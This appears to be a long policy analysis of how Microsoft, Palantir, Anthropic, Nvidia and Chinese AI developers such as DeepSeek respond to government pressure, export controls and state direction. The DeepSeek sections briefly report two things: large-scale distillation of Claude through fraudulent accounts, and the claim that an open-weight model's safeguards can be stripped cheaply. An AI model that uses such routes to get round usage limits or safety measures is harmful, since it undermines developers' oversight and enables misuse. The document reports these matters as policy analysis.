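Employees had campaigned for months, and in late August protesters occupied Smith's office at the company's headquarters, according to The National (2026). The protest group claimed credit for the cut-off, noting that it came less than a month after the sit-in. The Institute for Human Rights and Business argues instead, in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, that outside journalism and the legal review triggered Microsoft's action.

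The institute explains the timing better. Microsoft opened its review nine days after the Guardian's report and before the occupation, and it disabled only the services that the reporting had implicated. The protests probably made the findings harder for managers to ignore, and Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject. But staff alone had not changed the company's position in the months before the report, when they had no comparable evidence of a breach.

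Pressure from investors achieved less. In December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal that Microsoft assess how well its human rights checks worked. Microsoft still finished its inquiry in June 2026 and announced tighter controls on work with national security agencies. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that these controls include changes to how the company oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments.

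The law firm Covington & Burling, which investigated for Microsoft, confirmed the September findings. The Decoder criticised the final report because nobody had examined what the military data contained and because the report did not mention departures at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. According to the institute, the subsidiary's general manager and other senior staff had left, and Microsoft France had taken over its supervision. This was a considerable internal reform, but the organisers were still demanding a complete break in August 2026, as KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported.

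### When refusal pays

A simple calculation can show why the same demand is easy for one company to refuse and nearly impossible for another. It is only an illustration, and some of its inputs are guesses. Let g be the share of a company's revenue that a government buys directly. Let k be the further share, from other customers, that the government can drive away. Together, g + k is the company's dependence on that government. Let h be the share of revenue that the company would lose by complying, because customers leave or because staff resign and sales suffer. Refusal then pays when

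h > g + k.

For Palantir, g is 41% if the customer is the whole US government. The value of k is unknown, but the table uses an assumed 5% because Washington could influence allied governments and other defence contractors.

Israel's government buys far less from Microsoft. *Soykırımın teknoloji ayağı*, an article on the partisan Turkish news site Haksöz Haber, reports that Israel signed a software licence deal worth about $125.4 million during the first year of the war in Gaza. Microsoft's annual revenue was above $240 billion, so even if Israel paid the whole sum in one year, g would be about 0.05%. The deal may not cover some cloud services, so the table sets an upper limit of 0.1% for g. It uses the same limit for k because Israel has little influence over Microsoft's customers elsewhere.

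For Anthropic, g is at most 0.7%, the Pentagon agreement's share of its annualised revenue in February 2026. If the government drives away $2 billion in other business, the low end of what the company feared losing, k is 14%. Only that agreement counts towards g, so business from other federal agencies counts towards k.

| Company and government | Direct purchases (g) | Other revenue at risk (k) | Refusal pays if h is above |
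|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir and the United States | 41% | 5% (assumed) | 46% |
| Microsoft and Israel | 0.1% | 0.1% (assumed) | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, if it loses only the Pentagon agreement | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, if it also loses $2 billion elsewhere | 0.7% | 14% | 15% |

Palantir would almost never refuse on these terms. Even if k were zero, refusing would make financial sense only if complying with Washington cost Palantir more than four-fifths of its commercial revenue. This assumes that the government would retaliate by cancelling everything it buys from Palantir. Palantir might well lose only one contract if it declined a single ICE project. But Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic over a dispute with one department, so a contractor can no longer assume that a dispute with one agency won't spread to others.

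Microsoft needed very little reason to refuse. It could have lost more revenue from a few large customers who doubted that it would enforce its own privacy terms than from ending Unit 8200's subscriptions. It also kept the rest of its Israeli business, so refusing cost it less than it appears to in the table.

The result for Microsoft applies only to Israel. The US government buys much more from the company and can influence far more of its other customers, many of which are federal contractors. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use". The formula can explain why a company would enforce its terms against a small foreign customer but accept much looser terms with its own government, though Microsoft has not given this as its reason.

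Anthropic resembled Microsoft in its direct sales to the government, but its position became closer to Palantir's once the government threatened its other customers. A government therefore has little leverage over a company with many customers if it only threatens to stop its own purchases. To pressure such a company, it has to target the company's other buyers.

Courts can change k quickly. If Anthropic had thought in February that the government's measures had an even chance of lasting, the expected value of k would have been 7% and the threshold about 8%. Judge Lin's injunction in March lowered the risk that the measures would last. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September, long after Anthropic had made its choice, raised that risk again for defence work.

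It is harder to say whether Anthropic benefited from refusing, because nobody can observe h for a company that didn't comply. Claude gained users during the dispute, but many of them may have used it for free. Some of Anthropic's staff might have left if it had complied, and losing a few leading researchers can hurt a frontier lab far more than their salaries suggest.

### What the calculation leaves out

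The formula omits security clearances, which can matter more than a year's sales. Anthropic took 18 months to get its clearance, and a company that loses one may be unable to return for a long time, even if the next administration wants it back. Clearances can also make misuse harder to detect. An employee with a clearance from a foreign government may have to keep secret the work that head office needs to examine, which may be why Microsoft changed its oversight of such staff.

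Licensing gives a government power over a firm's sales to other customers, even customers the government can't influence. When export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, the sales at risk depended little on how much the government bought or how loyal any customer was.

Some leaders will also refuse a government even when refusing loses them money. Anthropic tied its two limits to its founding purpose, which doesn't depend on how much of its revenue comes from the government. Conviction can also lead a firm to accept government work at a loss. If Karp believes that American software companies owe the state their help, Palantir might take a contract that would cost it more in commercial business than it brought in.

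The formula also compares losses as if they all happened at once. An excluded supplier starts losing customers within days, while the benefits of a reputation for keeping promises may take years to appear. A company with large fixed costs and little cash might give in to a threat even if resisting would be more profitable over a decade. Delay can help a company that is growing fast outside government, because the same contract becomes a smaller part of its revenue each year. However, Palantir's sales to the US government have so far grown as fast as its other sales.

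## Nvidia: selling AI chips between Washington and Beijing

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that labs use to train and run AI models. It needs the consent of two rival governments to sell them in China. The US government has limited what Nvidia may sell to Chinese customers since 2022, and the Chinese government has limited what those customers may buy since 2025.

Nvidia obeyed each new rule, designed products that stayed just inside it, and lobbied for a looser one. Unlike Anthropic, it had no red line to defend. This approach earned it some business, but only briefly. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from its Hopper generation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping them.

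### Why governments control chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Governments can control the movement of chips much more easily than that of ideas or software, because customs officers can count chips and very few companies can make the best ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the H200, the most powerful Nvidia chip that the United States has licensed for sale to China.

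The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. It lists products by their technical performance, along with the countries and uses that require a licence. To ship a listed chip, an exporter applies for a licence and names the buyer and the intended use. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. They presume refusal for some buyers and decide case by case for others. Another rule extends these powers to chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington can control a shipment from Taiwan to China.

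The bureau's main measure of a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, the main threshold for export controls has been a TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack their performance into a small area. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China, has a TPP of about 2,400.

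### Designing to the limit

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which could calculate as fast as its banned A100 but had slower connections. A year later the bureau dropped the connection-speed test and limited processing performance instead, so the controls now covered the A800 and the newer H800. Nvidia then produced the H20, which was well below the new performance limit but had very fast memory. Fast memory helps a great deal when running a trained model.

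Each redesign was legal and let Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers. It also showed officials what their last rule had failed to cover, which gave them a reason to impose another.

In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 as well. On 9 April, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the chip and for any other chip with equal memory bandwidth or connection speed (Nvidia, 2025). On 14 April they told it the requirement would last indefinitely. They said they were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a group that favoured the restriction argued that this had already happened at Tencent and probably at DeepSeek. The group said only that breaches of the existing rules were "likely".

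Nvidia's access to the president did not protect it from the restrictions. DatacenterDynamics' *US govt imposes restrictions on Nvidia H20s* noted that press reports earlier that week had claimed the administration dropped the idea of restricting the H20 after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments because the restrictions made a product line built for the earlier rules "essentially useless" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The actual charge was $4.5 billion because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.

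### A share for the US government

In July 2025 the government reversed its position and assured Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20. In August Trump said that the United States would take 15% of the revenue in return. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected a share of 15% or more but had not published a rule requiring it. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. It also raised very little, as Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and 15% of that is $7.5 million.

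In December, after meeting President Xi Jinping in the autumn, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. From January 2026 the bureau considered applications case by case, subject to security conditions. This time the government claimed its share through a 25% tariff, which Nvidia had to pay by bringing the chips into the United States before sending them on to China. A tax on imports is easier to defend in court than one on exports. If the tariff applied to the full price, $2.4 billion of sales would bring in about $600 million.

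The payments weaken the security argument for the controls, because a chip that would help the Chinese military is just as useful to it after the US Treasury has been paid. They also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales, even if, as a defender of the policy could say, officials had judged the H200 an acceptable risk and the tariff was a separate matter. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

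### Beijing's refusals

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. By then, however, the main obstacle was in Beijing.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the H20's return, to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied this. The regulator cited proposals by US lawmakers to put location tracking in exported chips, so its suspicion had some basis, though nobody had shown that the H20 contained a backdoor. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The Financial Times reported that they had also taken offence at Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, for saying that America wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology. In September the regulator reportedly told large firms to stop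 buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

Beijing treated the H200 in much the same way. In July 2026 more Chinese companies were getting American licences, but deliveries remained negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first approved deliveries followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each buyer's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

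| Period and chip | Washington | Beijing | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, H20 | No licence needed | Purchases allowed | $4.6 billion in the quarter to 27 April |
| May to July 2025, H20 | Licence required | Purchases allowed | None |
| August to October 2025, H20 | Licences available, 15% share expected | Purchases discouraged | About $50 million in the quarter to 26 October |
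| January to July 2026, H200 | Case-by-case licences, 25% tariff | Large imports not approved | Negligible |
| August to October 2026, H200 | Case-by-case licences, 25% tariff | Limited imports approved | $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, all licensed Hopper chips |

Beijing's discouragement in 2025 reduced sales almost as completely as Washington's ban had. It also left chips waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Two people told Reuters that there were about 600,000 H200s there, in a report carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Judging by the prices in the same report, an H200 cost more than $35,000 a year earlier as part of a Chinese server. Even at half that price, 600,000 chips would be worth over $10 billion, four times the sales Nvidia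 reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold or the estimate is too high.

Chinese officials wanted domestic chipmakers to have customers, but China's AI companies needed more computing power than those chipmakers could supply. Reuters cited a July report that officials might let in fewer than 200,000 H200s for training models, and that they wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for running those models. Companies also looked for American products that needed no special permission. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

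### Which moves answered which

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors, missiles and other equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. By requiring export licences, it can restrict American manufacturers' access to these metals, much as Washington restricts Chinese AI companies' access to chips.

| First move | Response | Evidence of a link |
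|---|---|---|
| Trump announces broad tariffs, 2 April 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths, 4 April | Two days apart, and announced with China's other retaliation |
| China restricts rare earths | The United States allows the H20 again, July 2025 | Lutnick said the chips were part of a deal on magnets |
| US lawmakers propose tracking exported chips | China questions Nvidia about backdoors, 31 July 2025 | The Chinese regulator cited the proposals |
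| The United States extends export limits to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, 29 September 2025 | China greatly widens its rare-earth controls, 9 October | China's commerce ministry blamed recent American measures |
| The United States restricts remote use of chips, 16 November 2026 | China threatens countermeasures, 17 November | The ministry named the rule |

The H20's return in July 2025 shows that retaliation can also lead to a concession. Washington had blocked sales of the chip to China on security grounds, but allowed them when American factories were running short of magnets. After the October round of measures, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of that month, he and Xi agreed to suspend the newest measures on both sides for a year. They have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes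 linger*).

The table omits the H20 restriction because it is unclear whether it was a response to anything China did. It came five days after China's first rare-earth licensing rules, but American officials gave only the supercomputer risk as their reason. Beijing's limits on the H200 are also more than retaliation, because a government that wants an independent chip industry has reason to limit imports whatever Washington does.

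### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country. On 16 November 2026 the United States moved to restrict this too, with a rule that took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the main changes.

Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold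 have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments. The bureau added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to issue it. Agencies don't usually say this about their own rules, and it suggests that the bureau, whose head had reportedly been hurrying H200 approvals, did not lead the effort.

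The two governments' rules now conflict for Chinese AI companies. Beijing made them keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland, while Washington has made it harder for them to use American chips in data centres abroad.

Nvidia announced its halt in shipments the day after Washington published the rule, and the week after Huang resigned amid a scandal. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether shipments would resume. The rule's main changes leave the January policy on the H200 in place, so Beijing's import limits may have been just as important as the rule. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling the dispute, and EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on rare earths either. China's commerce ministry had said that it would retaliate if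 the United States were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion".

### The case for controls

Supporters of chip restrictions argue that computing power limits how many strong models a country can train and how widely it can use them, so the restrictions preserve an American lead. The best public estimates, from 2025, show a large gap. The research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. Its data covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide their machines. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis estimated that the 2025 output of Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would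 have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, with a smaller share in each of the next two years.

Prices on China's unofficial market also suggest that the controls have an effect. By the end of October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Some of the increase must come from growing demand and Beijing's own import limits, but buyers would not pay so much if good substitutes were easy to find.

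Smuggling weakens the controls, but nobody can measure well by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is not far below the 200,000 H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to admit legally in 2026, though even the highest smuggling estimates are small compared with what American companies buy. The November rule lists five countries because American officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted through them. House Democrats are also seeking records of an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

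### The case for selling

Huang made the opposing argument for years. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argued that if Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the revenue to develop better chips. Chinese programmers will also learn to write for Huawei's software instead of Nvidia's, and other countries may eventually follow. The controls would then delay China for a few years but leave the United States with a stronger competitor.

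The second part of the argument is that lost sales reduce what American firms can spend on research. This is hard to believe of Nvidia at present, because it has plenty of money and customers. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and licensed sales of Hopper chips to China made up about 2% of it. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, nearly twelve times what those sales brought in. However, the Chinese market would be worth much more without any controls, and smaller chipmakers have less to fall back on.

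The argument that export controls help Huawei is stronger, and China's chipmakers have gained customers since 2022. But it assumes Beijing would let Chinese companies remain dependent on Nvidia. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, Chinese officials held back purchases to protect domestic chipmakers, and Lutnick's remark about addiction gave them a good reason to. Looser American rules may do little to slow Chinese chipmaking, because Beijing can keep foreign chips out of any part of the market that its own firms can serve. It would admit them mainly for training advanced models, where it needs them most and where Washington is most worried about their use.

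Chip controls have a similar weakness. They give China a motive to build its own chips and a protected market for them, and the advantage they preserve lasts only until China succeeds. The main dispute is over how long that will take. People who expect AI to transform military power within a few years will value a short delay very highly, while those who expect a contest lasting decades will worry more about Huawei. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers already run some of their models on domestic chips.

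### Opposite lobbying, same rival

Nvidia's lobbying produced results. The decision to allow H200 sales to China followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters. Anthropic lobbied for the opposite policy. In April 2025 it urged the government to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule to keep America's advantage in computing power, and described smugglers who hid chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should concentrate on innovation instead of telling "tall tales". In January 2026 Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

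Both companies based their case on the race with China, and each stood to gain from the policy it recommended. Nvidia would have more customers, and Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors and fewer rival bidders for scarce chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which also buy huge numbers of chips, reportedly supported a bill in late 2025 that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence act. A company may be right that national security requires a policy it would profit from, but its saying so is poor evidence.

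The labs disagreed about export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in August 2025 that he doubted they would work, because China could build its own factories or find other ways around them. Despite its dispute with Anthropic, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company, which in turn committed to buying computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic wanted the US government to use export controls against China, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's models. The November rule later removed the Diffusion Rule's separate category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the June order shows that officials can stop a lab from serving foreigners without a standing rule of that kind.

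Since May, Nvidia has also been one of the Pentagon's suppliers for classified networks. It now seems to expect less from lobbying. On the day it announced that it would stop selling AI chips to China, it set up a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. The committee's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia forecast $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, not including any licensed Hopper sales to China.

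## DeepSeek and other Chinese developers under state direction

Like American developers, Chinese ones compete for customers, capital and chips, and their government influences the supply of all three. But in the best-documented case, the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek followed official advice only until the advice stopped working. Yet many American arguments for overriding a lab's limits assume that Chinese labs have no limits, because no company in China can refuse the state.

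### How the state steers developers

China's government approached AI much as it had approached 5G mobile networks, where companies such as Huawei had done well under state-led development, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Most of the industry now receives state money. WireScreen (2026), which traces company ownership, found that five leading start-ups each had capital from founders, technology platforms and the state, in different proportions. OpenAI said one of them, Zhipu, had received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment, according to Newsio's *Blacklisted by the U.S. and backed by Beijing* (2025).

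DeepSeek started with money from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, then the most advanced available, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. When DeepSeek raised outside capital in June 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round and kept control (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). State-backed institutions joined a later round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. This money came too late to explain DeepSeek's early success, though it may affect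 what the company does next.

The state also decides which models the Chinese public may use. Since 2023, developers have had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment. The rules require output that upholds the Communist Party's ideology, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence industry in China*. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes tests in which leading Chinese models evaded questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan or repeated the state's account of them.

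Officials use less formal means to influence where AI staff travel and which chips companies buy. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials were urging companies to buy Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's as early as 2024, according to Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024).

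### The January 2025 release and the American reaction

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. The company claimed its reasoning models matched or beat the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Investors sold Nvidia shares, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion in a day, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

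Chinese competition also changed what OpenAI released. In August 2025 the company published two open-weight models, which anyone could download and run independently. They were its first open-weight language models in more than five years. Altman said that competition from Chinese open models was not the only reason but "loomed large", according to Fortune's *China DeepSeek releases open source V3.1 model to rival OpenAI GPT-5* (2025). This commercial response had consequences for safety, because a lab that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over how people use the model.

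Washington reacted more slowly. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security (Claims Journal, *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims*, 2025). The administration later came close to adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. The White House held back to avoid raising tensions before Trump met Xi, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

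The Department of Homeland Security then took a narrower step, ordering civilian agencies in late July 2026 to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed using them. When the order became public in October, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The week before, Beijing had proposed its own restrictions on exporting advanced AI models.

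### Huawei's chips and a late model

Liang met Xi at a symposium in February 2025. After R1's release, officials encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Huawei's Ascend chips, according to three people cited in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips*. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on these chips and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but as of August DeepSeek had not completed a successful training run (TrendForce, 2025).

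DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for the less demanding work of running the finished model. Technical problems pushed the launch back from May, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

US export restrictions may have contributed to the delay. TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) cites a report that the delay was due to a shortage of Nvidia's H20, which the US had restricted in April, and that Liang was dissatisfied with the model's performance. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they are compatible. DeepSeek may have struggled because the US made Nvidia's chips scarce and China recommended a substitute that was not ready.

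DeepSeek kept adapting its models to Chinese hardware. It trained its V3.1 model, released in August 2025, with a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. It later let Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, test its V4 model before release, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*.

### The claim that DeepSeek aids the military

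In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the military and its suppliers. The official also accused the company of serving military research institutes, sharing user data with the surveillance apparatus, and seeking restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia (Taipei Times, 2025).

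Reuters could not verify the procurement records, and the official, who spoke anonymously, would not say whether DeepSeek had evaded export controls. DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices or its chips.

The chip evidence is ambiguous too. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, from the House Select Committee on China, says DeepSeek reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been" obtained by getting round export controls. The report that TechNode cites gives a figure of 50,000 for R1, including 30,000 H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence at the time.

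Stronger evidence of military interest appeared in November 2026, when two House committees described a July notice that specified DeepSeek for a military cyber training range, where it would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A request from May named DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax, all to run on an internal network with no internet connection. The committees did not identify a live operation that had used DeepSeek, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Some institutions within the Chinese military are still sceptical of the model's usefulness (Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*).

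These records show what the military wanted to buy, but they are weak evidence that DeepSeek helped it. The company publishes its weights, so a contractor can install the model on a military network without asking DeepSeek. Recorded Future (2025) judges that China's military and defence industry have very likely also built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI. The official's claim that DeepSeek provided technical services would be more damaging if true, because a company has to choose to provide them, but the official published no evidence for it.

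The committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

### Military-civil fusion and who wins the contracts

Military-civil fusion is China's strategy for joining its civilian and defence sectors so that the armed forces can draw on commercial technology. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence policy. American officials sometimes act as if every Chinese technology company already follows it.

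Procurement records show a less uniform picture. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and classified the 338 organisations that had won at least two. The table covers the contracts with disclosed values.

| Type of supplier | Total value | Share of value | Average contract |
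|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,000 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,000 |

Companies that report no state ownership made up almost three-quarters of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But the state-owned companies received most of the money, and eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state-owned or tied to the defence sector. The study covers only public notices, and some apparently private companies almost certainly have undisclosed links to the state.

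In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), policy analyst Charles Sun overstates the role of private firms when he writes that they are "doing most of the delivering". His claim is more accurate for DeepSeek, since private companies won most of the contracts to integrate its models into military systems.

McFaul and his co-authors find it unclear whether the fusion policy caused any of this, because companies also have ordinary business reasons to bid. A small public contract can lead to larger ones that are closed to outsiders, margins can be higher than in civilian work, and registered suppliers receive subsidies. At least 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts and 1,560 won one, so if a company declined a job, the military could usually find another company to do it. The United States can also replace companies that decline, but it has far fewer alternatives.

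Sun argues that American chip controls have also drawn Chinese companies towards military work. Companies that cannot easily buy Nvidia's chips turn to Huawei's, whose use may have become an unofficial condition of selling to the state, and they take military work to show their loyalty. If he is right, a policy meant to slow China's military AI also pushes private firms towards the military, which gives Washington a reason to tighten the controls. The argument is plausible, but Sun doesn't compare these companies with similar ones that kept their access to Nvidia's chips, and subsidies alone might explain their bids for military work.

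### Accusations of copying American models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. Labs legitimately distill their own models, but American labs forbid competitors to distill theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work.

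In a joint report with the Select Committee, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) says federal investigations also found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Beijing has dismissed the accusations. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of a 2025 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's examples of reasoning, though its training data from the web may have included text written by AI. Their answer doesn't address the later accusations about Claude.

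Anthropic's numbers suggest an organised effort, but they come from the accuser and do not show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. The size of that improvement matters for policy because blocking the accounts would slow Chinese labs down if they depend heavily on American outputs, but would achieve much less if they use the outputs mainly to save time.

Anthropic used its findings to argue for tighter chip controls, reasoning that large-scale distillation also requires computing power. The House committees want to penalize companies that extract capabilities this way and to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

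### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In a more recent comparison, limited to hacking, an American lab reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House report does not name the lab, which may have had a commercial interest in the result, but it adds that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model in cyber.

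A five-month gap in one skill doesn't imply the same gap in others. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that policymakers should look at what Chinese systems can do, not only at how far behind they are. This argument is persuasive for open-weight models, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and, according to the House report, remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

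### Each country's labs point to the other's

American labs have cited DeepSeek to argue for different policies. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI called it "state-controlled" and asked for relief from US state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use copyrighted material and American ones could not. Anthropic cited the same rivals in support of export controls. The House committees' first set of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", addresses the lack of an American open-weight model that can compete on price and performance.

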